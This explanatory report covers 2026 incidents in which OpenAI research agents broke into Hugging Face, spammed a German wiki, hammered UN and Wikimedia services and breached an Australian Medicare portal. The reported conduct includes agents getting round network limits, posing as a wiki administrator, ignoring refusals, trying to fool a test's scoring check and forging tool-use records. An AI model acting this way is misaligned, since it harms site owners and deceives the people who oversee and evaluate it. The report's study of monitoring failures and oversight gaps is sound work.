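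The statement did not mention the outage or the events of May and June. OpenAI first described the message board at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The 27 June decision to let the tests continue appears in the technical report of 26 August.

### What the agents reached and what kept working

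At Hugging Face, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets for its website. They took full control of at least one underlying server, obtained administrator-level access to one group of servers, and created a highly privileged program in a second group. The data they took included four private code repositories and credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, internal network and staff messaging platform.

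They also copied private data from datasets stored on the site, including a large file from one user's account, and put some of the private data they had collected in public datasets. One agent altered a private code repository and proposed the change for adoption, but the change never became part of Hugging Face's live software.

OpenAI mentions no loss of service for Hugging Face's users in its description of the intrusion, but does not rule one out. The known harm is therefore unauthorised access and copying, including of private user files, plus the work of investigating the intrusion and replacing credentials. Hugging Face's Adrien Carreira, who helped write its technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", which is consistent with the absence of a reported outage.

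By 28 July OpenAI had identified four accounts on four other services that the agents had entered during the incident, using credentials exposed on the internet. The agents also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company, and launched part of the attack from there. Modal says its own platform remained secure.

OpenAI states that the events "did not affect OpenAI customer data, product functionality, or availability". This is plausible because the package service and the servers the agents took over belonged to its research systems. The July outage disrupted OpenAI's own research, and the damage was serious enough that OpenAI began a full rebuild of the affected group of servers.

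OpenAI's assurance has limited outside support. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the extent of the security breach. The security firm CrowdStrike helped check key findings, but OpenAI had hired the firm to assist its lawyers.

### What drove the agents

This happened partly because OpenAI ran the tests with fewer safeguards than its products have. It deliberately removed the filters. It also left out the standard instructions to stay within bounds and the system in which a second model reviews risky actions. In early experiments after the incident, agents were more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the software and instructions used for ChatGPT.

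The lack of monitoring is harder to justify. OpenAI already used software to check the written reasoning of most of its internal coding agents for signs of trouble, but did not use it on these tests. Monitoring an agent does not make it less capable, so the purpose of the test gave no reason to leave it out. OpenAI believes its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it had improved that system using what it learned from the incident, which makes the result look better than it otherwise would. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and the alert of 27 June had not stopped the tests.

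Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22 per cent) had never been answered correctly by any OpenAI model. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. This is strong evidence that unsolvable tasks drew agents to the board, although some of the 198 may have been very hard rather than unsolvable.

ExploitGym puts the share of impossible tasks higher, at roughly 30 to 40 per cent. It counts a task as impossible if nobody can break into the target through the specified weakness. The figures may differ because OpenAI counted correct answers, which an agent can sometimes get without using that weakness.

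An agent in this position had no good way to stop. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist and let some agents reason far more than its products allow. The longer agents worked, the more likely they were to join the message board. Training had also sometimes rewarded agents for working around a problem. In one exercise, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original found a way to reach it, copied it and received a high score.

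The attack on Hugging Face could not have improved the agents' scores. Within four hours, the agents had found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the joint investigation. But they had read the published description of the test and concluded that the scoring software would check how they had obtained each answer, so they spent days looking for ways to fool that check. OpenAI's version had no such check, and the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

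OpenAI wrote in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face to get the test solutions, and in August it still listed looking up solutions as a main reason. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. Their explanation is more convincing because it accounts for why agents that already had the answers kept going. It also means that hiding the answers better would probably not have prevented the attack.

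### The METR and Redwood investigation

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

OpenAI gave them the contents of the main message board (more than 70,000 messages and files) and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. They worked out from these that roughly 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and that about 700 of those agents took part in the attack. To test how complete the material was, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had sent them. They estimate that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the activity on the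 board.

The numbers are solid estimates but not exact, because some agents communicated elsewhere and many transcripts had small gaps. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false records of tool use, which agents had created while testing ways to deceive the scoring software. The investigators found only small, easily spotted false records, but could not rule out better-hidden ones.

The amount of text caused a bigger problem, because three people could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days. They gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the investigators sometimes noticed only much later. They also tended to accept the attacking agents' view of events. In one case, an analysis agent did not make clear that an attacking agent had submitted a malicious change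 to Hugging Face's code. The investigators checked what they could by hand, but warn that other errors probably remain. The totals are more reliable than the accounts of individual agents, which often depend on a summary that nobody could fully verify.

OpenAI also controlled the scope. It set the period at 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the material dated from 7 July or later. The investigators answered seven agreed questions about the agents' behaviour. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or how it handled the incident, and they did not see its technical report before publication. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text. They state that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this worry affected some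 of their drafting decisions.

Their work is good evidence of what the agents did and why, but it provides no independent check on how OpenAI responded to the alert of 27 June or the outage of 4 July. The most important lesson of the case therefore still depends on OpenAI's own account of its mistakes. OpenAI had little reason to invent facts that make it look worse, but it could choose what to leave out. It has since widened its review of its agents' past activity, tightened its safeguards and paused some training.

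### The lawsuit against OpenAI

On 29 September 2026, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The group argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). It wants the court to bar those agents from entering other organisations' computers without permission and to order changes to what it considers unsafe development practices.

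OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, called the break-in a serious incident but said the lawsuit was "completely without merit", according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. OpenAI had already admitted that its agents broke in, so the dispute will probably be about legal responsibility and what a court may order.

LASST may first have to show that it can sue, because the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, not LASST's. LASST claims it was harmed because it had to divert resources from its normal work to educate regulators and the public about the incident. If the court does not accept this as an injury, the case could end without a decision on whether a developer is liable for what its agents do without being told to. Hugging Face did not respond to a request for comment on the case.

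By mid-November 2026, no ruling had been reported. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reported that a group of nonprofits had gone further on 12 November, suing OpenAI and four other developers to stop all work on the most advanced models, and that Florida's request for a court order against OpenAI was still pending.

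## OpenAI agents on a German wiki and on Wikimedia, UN and US government sites

In spring 2026, OpenAI was also running agents that it allowed to look things up on the web, unlike the ones that broke into Hugging Face. Some posted thousands of messages on other people's websites, and others requested data far more persistently than a person would.

The sites were mainly small wikis and public databases, and the known harm was mostly clean-up work and extra load. OpenAI has admitted its part in some cases. In others, the link to OpenAI depends on usernames, internet addresses and similar traces that outsiders found.

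### How a German wiki became a message board

DseWiki, short for Deutsches Software Entwickler Wiki, is a German-language site where programmers share notes and anyone can edit the pages. The site is 25 years old and had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*.

The agents began posting there on 11 May 2026. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes their work as some kind of web research benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models. According to the outside researchers who found the posts, as reported in *OpenAI-KI umging Kontrollen über deutschsprachiges Wiki* (dpa-AFX), the agents had to find information online over several rounds, with much less time from the second round onwards. Some of them also received questions that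 other agents had already answered.

An agent that could see earlier answers therefore had a big advantage. Agents used DseWiki to leave results, links and predictions about which questions would come next. They also exchanged advice on getting around OpenAI's restrictions. On 20 June one of them posted a way around a network limit, and 14 minutes later another replied that it worked, according to Centrum.cz's *AI Agenti od OpenAI řádili na německé wiki*.

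OpenAI had meant the agents only to read the web. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* reports that they had permission to consult DseWiki but not to post or change anything. The agents could still edit the wiki because its old software accepted edits in a form that the restriction did not block.

OpenAI could not easily have limited its agents to a short list of permitted addresses, because an agent that searches the web needs to open pages nobody listed in advance. Monitoring outgoing traffic would have been more practical. Someone watching it might miss a few stray edits but would probably notice thousands of edits to one obscure website.

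### Why the counts differ

Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. The researchers' figure was about 18,000 posts. Centrum.cz explains that the higher figure comes from a wider analysis of public wiki pages, but many outlets, including The Indian Express (2026), gave it as the number for DseWiki alone.

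Other reports give different totals. ICT Business puts the edits on DseWiki at nearly 17,000. The Spanish news agency EFE, in Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*, reports that the researchers attributed 14,666 edits on 4,584 pages to 3,103 agents between 11 May and 2 July. This lower figure may exclude edits that they could not match to a particular agent. By any of these counts, the site received thousands of edits in a few weeks, compared with about two a year before.

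### What the volunteers had to clean up

An administrator started deleting the agents' pages in June, but the agents wrote new ones faster. According to Willison's timeline, the site received about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, an average of more than one a minute. It had needed almost no supervision for years.

On 19 June one agent noticed that pages were being deleted in alphabetical order and told the others to look for a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ". Agents also posed as one of the administrators, using an account with an almost identical name, so volunteers had to check who had written a message as well as what it said.

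By EFE's figures, each agent made fewer than five edits on average. A rate limit on each agent would have done little, since hardly any agent needed to post much. OpenAI would have needed a cap on the total its agents could send to one website, or an effective limit on writing.

### How outsiders traced the posts to OpenAI

Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, an AI researcher and former trader, found the posts in late August while searching the web for unauthorised agent activity. They published their findings on 4 September with Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen.

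About half of the usernames, such as "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26", seemed to refer to OpenAI. The researchers traced 98.5 per cent of the suspicious edits to Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. They also found that people at OpenAI had visited the wiki after the activity.

Each of these clues is fairly weak by itself, because anyone can choose a username and many companies rent computers from Azure. Together they were good evidence that the agents were OpenAI's, and OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September. According to dpa-AFX, OpenAI confirmed only this and did not comment on details such as the false administrator account.

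Those details are still well supported, because the wiki's software, not the agents, recorded the edits. The agents' purpose is less certain, because the researchers inferred it from the messages and only OpenAI has the instructions it gave. Maurice Chiodo of Cambridge University, who read some of the messages, told Reuters that they resembled "the operation of some sort of underground network". However, a group of agents trying to answer timed questions could produce messages like these without any aim beyond the test.

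### What OpenAI knew and when

OpenAI officials learned of the DseWiki posts weeks before Reuters published its story on 4 September but did not disclose them while executives dealt with the Hugging Face break-in. *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki* (2026), a later Reuters report carried by The Business Times, adds that OpenAI did not immediately answer when Reuters asked what it had known and why it had waited.

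The researchers think OpenAI found out as early as June. The wiki received visits from internet addresses associated with the company that month, and the number of posts then fell sharply. If they are right, Stanciuc's claim in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (2026) that nobody noticed until late August is wrong. But the evidence for June is circumstantial. The visits suggest that someone at OpenAI had seen the pages, and the fall in posts could reflect either a deliberate fix or the end of that series of tests.

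Both dates could be correct if staff knew in June and senior officials learned later, as happened with the message board in OpenAI's package service.

OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. It also said that the German activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face intrusion and would not have belonged in a report on it. The researchers agree at least that a different model seems to have powered the DseWiki agents. This explains why OpenAI left the wiki out of its report on the intrusion, but not why it published nothing about the wiki elsewhere.

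OpenAI explained that in a post on X on 5 September. It had considered the wiki posts a case of misalignment, meaning behaviour that a model's developers did not intend, similar to examples in its earlier safety reports. It now accepted that it needed standards for disclosing incidents, "not just misalignment properties of our models". A general statement that a model sometimes ignores restrictions may help a researcher, but a volunteer in Germany cannot learn from it who is filling up the wiki or whom to ask to stop.

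### Whether it was hacking

Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, called the DseWiki activity a hacking attempt. OpenAI disputed this, citing its own analysis.

OpenAI has a reasonable point about most of the posts. DseWiki lets anyone edit, so an agent that adds a page has not broken into anything. Reuters itself later wrote, in a report carried by The Express Tribune (2026), that the agents' activity on other sites did not amount to hacking and was in some respects closer to spam.

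But the researchers also found agents looking for security flaws in DseWiki. If the researchers read the messages correctly, "attempt" is a fair word for that search, even though most of the activity was spam. The false administrator account is harder to classify because it involved deception but apparently gave the agents no extra powers.

Even without the embarrassment, OpenAI would have had reason to care about the label, because companies have established procedures for reporting a cyberattack but few for reporting spam from their own tests. According to dpa-AFX, the disclosure rules that OpenAI promised in September cover incidents that fall short of a classic cyberattack. This report counts the posts as uninstructed actions under either label, because the agents wrote to the sites when OpenAI had allowed them only to read.

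### The European Commission's response

On 7 September the European Commission, the EU's executive, confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said it was examining the report and was in close contact with the company. He would not say when the report had arrived, so it is unclear whether OpenAI told the Commission before or after Reuters published its story.

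Regnier's quoted remarks describe the Commission only reading a report and asking questions, though The Brussels Times called this an investigation. The Commission had gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models only on 2 August. The Act requires these developers to report serious incidents, and Regnier stressed that the reports must be accurate about the measures a company proposes. On 1 September he had separately confirmed that the Commission had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers.

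This is mild friction between public authorities and a foreign company. The Commission did not accuse the US government of anything, and Regnier announced no penalty.

After OpenAI's report to Brussels, Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly who has campaigned for AI regulation, asked whether the company had stonewalled Congress while answering the EU, and whether this proved the need for mandatory rules, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI reported to the authority with the legal power to demand a report, which is at least consistent with his view.

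### More sites, and weaker evidence

Other people started searching for more sites after the DseWiki story came out. Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had found 12 more websites by 9 September and that agents had requested one page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times. Reuters reviewed six independent investigations and reported more than 10 previously undisclosed sites. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a California nonprofit, said he had found 18 sites that agents used between May and July.

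A group of volunteers called Swarmchasers, who organise on Discord, traced likely AI agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) cautions that most of the finds consisted of only a handful of posts and that nobody had independently confirmed many of them. The volunteers could usually read what an agent had posted but not tell which company was running it.

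These totals should not be added together, because the searches overlapped and each searcher decided what to count. Axios wrote on 10 September that OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki. Five days earlier, OpenAI had made the slightly broader statement that its agents "wrote to several internet sites", but it did not list them. A site owner who found strange posts therefore had no simple way to check whether OpenAI was responsible.

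### What Wikimedia found

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, checked its records and published the results on 5 October. It found three kinds of activity by agents it believes OpenAI operated.

Agents had edited Wikimedia's wikis without asking for the approval that Wikipedia requires for bots. Almost all the edits were trials on practice pages, and none appeared on pages that ordinary readers see. A few changed the settings of a citation tool. The foundation thinks these may have been a malicious attempt to use the tool to fetch data from other websites.

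Agents also tried and failed to compromise Etherpad, a public note-taking tool that Wikimedia hosts. Other agents used it to take notes on their tasks. The Wikimedia Foundation saw no sign that these notes led to coordination like that on DseWiki, and no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data.

The agents' heaviest activity was downloading. They made millions of requests to Wikimedia's APIs and crawled millions of pages, mainly on Wikidata, a volunteer-maintained database of facts, and Wikimedia Commons, a library of images and other media. They also sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service. Wikimedia wrote that this traffic "may have contributed to a partial outage" of the service in May.

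AI companies were already straining public websites before 2026, mostly with crawlers, programs that copy pages in bulk to collect training data. In 2025 Wikimedia reported that bots had increased its use of bandwidth (the amount of data it sends out) by 50 per cent since 2024. Bots also accounted for 65 per cent of its most resource-consuming traffic. Crawlers put more load on servers because they also request obscure pages that must be fetched or built, whereas human readers tend to visit the same popular pages, which a website can serve from stored copies. An agent can be harder to plan for than a crawler because its next request depends on what the last one returned, and it may keep trying variations when it fails.

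### How heavy querying exhausts a shared service

The Wikidata Query Service answers questions that no single page can answer, such as which bridges were built before 1900 in countries with more than ten million people. The service has to find all the bridges, check their dates, match each one to a country and look up that country's population. It can return a stored result only if somebody recently asked exactly the same question.

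Each query therefore occupies processing power and memory until it finishes. Suppose a service handles 40 queries at a time and each takes two seconds, so it finishes 20 a second. If 25 arrive every second, the backlog grows by five a second. After a minute, 300 queries are waiting, and a new one waits 15 seconds before the service starts on it. Some users give up and try again, which makes the queue longer.

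Delays begin before a service reaches its limit, because queries arrive in bunches. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with one server and random arrivals, the average time to get an answer is

T = S / (1 − ρ)

where S is the average time the server needs for one query and ρ is the share of its capacity in use. If S is two seconds, an answer takes four seconds on average when the server is half busy, 20 seconds at 90 per cent and 200 seconds at 99 per cent. Real services have many servers and cut off queries that run too long, but they show the same pattern. A modest amount of extra traffic does little harm on a quiet day and can make a busy service unusable.

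The number of queries is only a rough guide to the load, since one complicated query can take more work than thousands of simple ones. A rate limit that counts requests may therefore miss the clients that create the most load. It also works less well against many agents that each send a few requests than against one program that sends many.

### Whether OpenAI's agents caused the Wikidata outage

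Wikimedia's wording supports only the claim that the agents may have contributed to the outage. The foundation did not write that they caused it, or that the query service would have stayed up without them. It also hedged on who operated the agents, writing that it "believes" OpenAI did.

Wikimedia's explanation is technically plausible, because hundreds of thousands of queries can overload a service like this if they arrive close together. If agents had spread 300,000 queries evenly through May, the service would have received about one every nine seconds, which is unlikely to overload it unless the queries were very demanding. The same number in an hour would be about 83 a second. Wikimedia did not say when the queries arrived or how long the outage lasted.

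The evidence that would most strengthen the case is a chart of the load on the service before and during the outage, broken down by visitor. If OpenAI's agents caused most of a sudden rise in load, and the service recovered when they stopped, they would be the likely cause of the outage. If other bots were also sending unusually heavy traffic that day, the agents might have added only a little to an overload that would have happened anyway.

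Wikimedia runs the service and has its logs, so its view deserves more weight than an outsider's guess. It also wants AI companies to pay more of the cost of the traffic they generate, which gives it some reason to stress the harm. But its statement is cautious about the outage while otherwise very critical of those companies, which makes its account more believable. Headlines sounded firmer, such as *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity* (Holt, 2026). "Links" is accurate, but readers could easily take it to mean that Wikimedia had established the cause.

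The outage is still one of the few at a public service in this period that is plausibly connected to AI agents. The evidence that AI caused it is much weaker than in the cases of PocketOS and OpenAI's own package service.

Wikimedia asked AI companies to at least make their agents easy to identify, so that website owners can decide how to deal with them. Administrators could then slow down or block agents without also blocking human readers, although identification would not prevent an overload. It would also have made the May outage much easier to explain.

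### Thousands of queries to a UN statistics platform

Between 13 April and 19 June 2026, agents sent more than 16,500 queries to UNCTADstat, the economic data platform of UN Trade and Development. They were looking for figures on subjects such as food trade and productive capacity.

The Wall Street Journal based its report of the case on an analysis by Rowan Howard-Jones, an independent researcher who used data from the research laboratory Transluce. Howard-Jones considers it "highly likely" that OpenAI operated the agents, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times*. Some requests carried labels such as "CHATGPTTEST1", and the activity was connected to another public wiki that researchers had already associated with OpenAI's agents.

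OpenAI told the Journal that it was reviewing the findings and had offered to brief the UN. The offer was not an admission of responsibility, though TechRadar took OpenAI's response to imply some form of ownership. OpenAI went further in a statement to TechCrunch, relayed in Fakti.bg's *OpenAI AI agents bombarded UN website with 16,000 queries*, saying that its initial review had found some overlap between the activity described and misbehaviour it had already investigated. The attribution is therefore probable, but less certain than for DseWiki.

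When ordinary requests failed, the agents guessed at the names of data fields, tried again with different wording and sent requests through other websites' tools. Howard-Jones calls this brute force, which means trying many possibilities until one works.

Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, judged that the UN activity was mostly aggressive data gathering. The query rate supports this view, since even 16,500 queries over 68 days average about 240 a day, or ten an hour, which a statistics website should be able to handle unless they come in bursts. The agents requested figures that the UN publishes for everyone, and the access keys involved were already public. Nobody has confirmed that the agents took private data or broke into UN systems.

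Stamos's description accounts less well for the agents' persistence. A research assistant who cannot download a table might reasonably try a second link, but most would write to the statistics office before making hundreds of guesses through third-party services. The same persistence could do real damage on a vulnerable system that holds private records. Stamos's word "mostly" allows for this. The UN case is best understood as a minor incident for UN Trade and Development and a more serious warning for whoever ran the agents, who had apparently set no effective limit on how the agents responded to a refusal.

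Howard-Jones could not establish the agents' exact tasks, so it is also unclear how far they departed from their instructions. If someone had told them to get the data by any available means, much of their behaviour would be what the operator asked for, and the fault would lie mainly in the instructions.

### US government sites and the count of 55

UNCTADstat was one of many sites. Asymmetric Security, a security firm, counted 55 websites in its own examination of the agents' activity. That number does not mean that agents broke into 55 websites, and it is not directly comparable with the earlier counts of wikis, since receiving too many queries affects a site differently from receiving thousands of posts.

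OpenAI confirmed that its agents had made attempts on the websites of the US Department of Education, the Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. It said these were not breaches.

Given the confirmation, it is well established that OpenAI's agents were involved. The claim that they breached nothing is harder to assess, because OpenAI had an interest in making it and the agencies' own logs would be better evidence. It is plausible, though, because agents with research tasks had an ordinary reason to visit all three bodies' sites, which publish large amounts of data such as school statistics, economic figures and company filings. The full name of the backup page on DseWiki, "ZZZDataUSAConstructionWageLive", fits this explanation, as it suggests that at least some agents were looking for figures on American wages.

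"Not a breach" can also cover a wide range of behaviour, from requesting a public table too often to trying and failing to get past an access check. The website's owner would want to know which happened, because an attempt blocked by one website's defences might succeed elsewhere. In Australia, OpenAI's agents did get into a government system, the Medicare statistics portal.

### OpenAI's review of past activity

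After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI began searching its records for other cases. In a late September blog post, it said it had about 50 petabytes of data to review, enough to fill 50,000 one-terabyte laptops. It expects the work to take months. OpenAI told TechCrunch that it was dealing with the most serious incidents first while extending the review to lower-risk ones, including excessive queries.

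The review costs OpenAI more than US$500,000 a day, or about $15 million a month, according to a Guardian report of 3 October summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026). Both the cost and the amount of data are OpenAI's own figures. They help explain the delays, but OpenAI also has an interest in showing how hard it is working. Much of the expense results from checking too little at the time, since an alert during a test would have left only one group of agents and a few days of records to review.

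By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations, according to Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*. This total also comes from OpenAI's blog post. NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* quotes OpenAI's admission that its models sometimes "did not have the ideal restrictions applied". OpenAI still considered the Hugging Face case the most severe it had found.

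The most recent total OpenAI is known to have given is "more than 100", and the true number is now higher. On 2 October the company disclosed that its agents had entered a New South Wales government website in June and accessed old, non-public data on bushfires. OpenAI found this on 29 September, three days after the date of the published count, and told the state government after a 48-hour review.

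The total is the number of organisations that OpenAI contacted. Some of them may have received only unwanted posts or too many requests, so it is a poor measure of the number of break-ins. It could also leave out cases, because OpenAI can notify only the organisations it identifies in its own records, and outsiders were the first to detect the Hugging Face intrusion and to make the DseWiki posts public.

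## The breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website and read non-public files while looking up figures on medical spending. The website publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government in September. Ministers consider the direct harm minor, but the government has since promised a law on AI safety.

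Much of what the public knows about the response comes from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled them in parliament on 23 November at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on them.

### From a research task to a break-in

The agent ran on an internal model that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. According to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, Reuters called it a prototype and said the break-in happened during training.

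The break-in happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on Friday 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency that compiles health statistics. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare. The portal is mainly for researchers who want totals, such as how often doctors bill for a particular test.

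The portal blocked some of the agent's requests. According to Information Age, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", and his deputy, Richard Marles, said that it chose to "scale the fence". In an email to Services Australia, OpenAI said that the model had found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without an account or password. It had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, created a small test file and read it back.

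The test file shows that the agent could write to the server as well as read from it. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had deleted anything or kept a way to regain access.

Nobody had asked this agent to break into anything, which makes the breach a clearer case of uninstructed action than the attack on Hugging Face, where agents taking a hacking test went after the wrong target. In a Reuters report carried by Cyprus Mail, Maurice Chiodo of Cambridge University called the breach "a significant escalation in seriousness" from similar recent incidents. His description fits the target and the harmless task the agent had been given better than the scale of the damage, which was far greater in the Hugging Face intrusion.

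Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, wants tests to examine how agents complete a task as well as whether they succeed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*. If testers grade only the final answer, an agent that breaks into a server to get a figure can score as well as one that finds it in a published table.

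OpenAI could have kept the safeguards of its public models and monitored the agent's actions closely enough to notice a break-in the same day. Instead, it found the breach weeks later, when it reviewed past activity after the Hugging Face attack.

There is strong evidence that an OpenAI agent breached the portal. OpenAI admitted it, and Services Australia confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability. The vulnerability alone does not prove who used it, so the portal's logs would be the best independent evidence. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, joined a forensic investigation, but the government has not published the results.

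### What the agent did not reach

The breached statistics portal is separate from the main Medicare system, which Marles said had "not been in any way compromised". The Straits Times overstated the event by describing it as a breach of Australia's health insurance system.

OpenAI said its review found no evidence of access to patient records. Marles said the portal holds only aggregated data, with no individual claims, benefit payments, bank details or medical histories. His statement, if correct, is more reassuring because it means the portal had no patient records for an agent to find.

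The agent could still have used the portal to reach other systems. Albanese said in September that the available evidence showed no broader compromise of the network, and OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent had obtained credentials. Both had an interest in calming the public, and outsiders cannot check either statement until the government publishes more.

Albanese also said OpenAI's models may have visited the websites of three other public bodies, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, Victoria's health department and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Marles called these visits "entirely normal" and said they had involved only public information. This seems slightly generous for the institute, where the agent had tried to get non-public data, though it may only have requested a restricted table.

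By 6 October, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites. These probably include the New South Wales site with old bushfire data, which OpenAI had disclosed four days earlier.

### Whether the impact was minor

Marles told Australians on the day of the announcement that the impact was "relatively minor". Albanese said in November that the direct implications were minor but that the incident was still serious, because a similar one elsewhere could do more harm.

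The Medicare portal case involved aggregate statistics and internal file names. By comparison, the Medibank breach of 2022 exposed the personal and health data of about 9.7 million people, and the MediSecure breach disclosed in 2024 affected about 12.9 million. None of the published accounts of the Medicare case mentions an outage, so the main known consequence is the work of investigating and repairing the portal.

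Albanese's qualification is also fair. The harm was small mainly because the portal contained little sensitive information. No control at OpenAI is known to have restrained the agent, and it might have behaved the same way on a server holding patient files.

### OpenAI's delay

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, about eight weeks after it happened. The company waited another 29 days to tell Services Australia.

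Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later said the company had wanted to understand more facts first. That is reasonable, because a company that reports too early may cause needless alarm or have to correct itself, but Services Australia needed few facts to start protecting the portal. The vulnerability was still there in mid-September, so for about four weeks OpenAI knew of a break-in to a government server while the server's owner did not know it needed fixing.

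OpenAI sent its email at 2.42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September, to an address for the public to report security problems. The email described a "security vulnerability", listed what the model had done and offered a briefing with supporting evidence. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) says Guardian Australia reported that OpenAI had used AI to help write the email.

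The choice of address is hard to defend, because OpenAI had much better contacts. Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in California about a week earlier to discuss working together on advanced AI. It is not publicly known whether Altman knew of the breach when they met, but his security team had known for weeks.

### Nine days inside the government

Services Australia's cyber security team found the email during a daily check of the inbox at 2.12 p.m. on Friday 11 September, almost 36 hours after OpenAI sent it.

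The team started to assess the report that afternoon. On Monday 14 September it began checking whether the vulnerability was real, and Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, gave other technology executives "an initial heads-up". Analysts kept investigating overnight while colleagues worked to secure the system. On Tuesday the team confirmed the vulnerability with help from its penetration testing specialists, who try to break into systems to find weaknesses. Services Australia informed ASD's Australian Cyber Security Centre the same day.

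The rest of the government learned of the breach later. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute were told nine days after OpenAI's email, which would be Saturday 19 September. Albanese was already in the United States for meetings with technology companies and the UN General Assembly. He announced the breach at a press conference in New York on 24 September, Australian time, two weeks after the email and 97 days after the break-in. According to the tabled messages, government staff had worried that OpenAI would announce the breach first.

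Some of this delay was reasonable. A public inbox for security tips is likely to attract many mistaken reports, and an agency cannot call the Prime Minister's office about each one. But OpenAI had written that its own model had already used a weakness to read internal files. Services Australia could have contacted OpenAI to check that the email was genuine, then warned the Cyber Security Centre that day, before proving that the weakness existed.

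Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke later said that the gap between the discovery of a vulnerability and its use by attackers had shrunk from about two and a half years to about 10 hours, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. If that is even roughly correct, then even with a daily check, attackers could have exploited a newly reported weakness well before anyone at the agency read the email.

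### An old portal and no alarm

Services Australia had not noticed the break-in during the 12 weeks before OpenAI's email. Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had not detected it, but the government has not published an answer.

The portal was a legacy system. After the breach, Gallagher asked for its data to be moved to data.gov.au, the government's newer and better protected site for public data. The government also ordered departments to review the security of other outdated systems, an order that became public on 29 September (CNA, *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack*, 2026).

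In June 2024 the Australian National Audit Office found that Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber security incidents were only "partly effective", according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024). The auditors also found that the agency was not well placed to keep operating or recover after a major breach. The audit makes the slow response to the portal breach less surprising, but it does not explain what went wrong with the portal, because it was two years old by the time of the break-in and concerned much larger emergencies.

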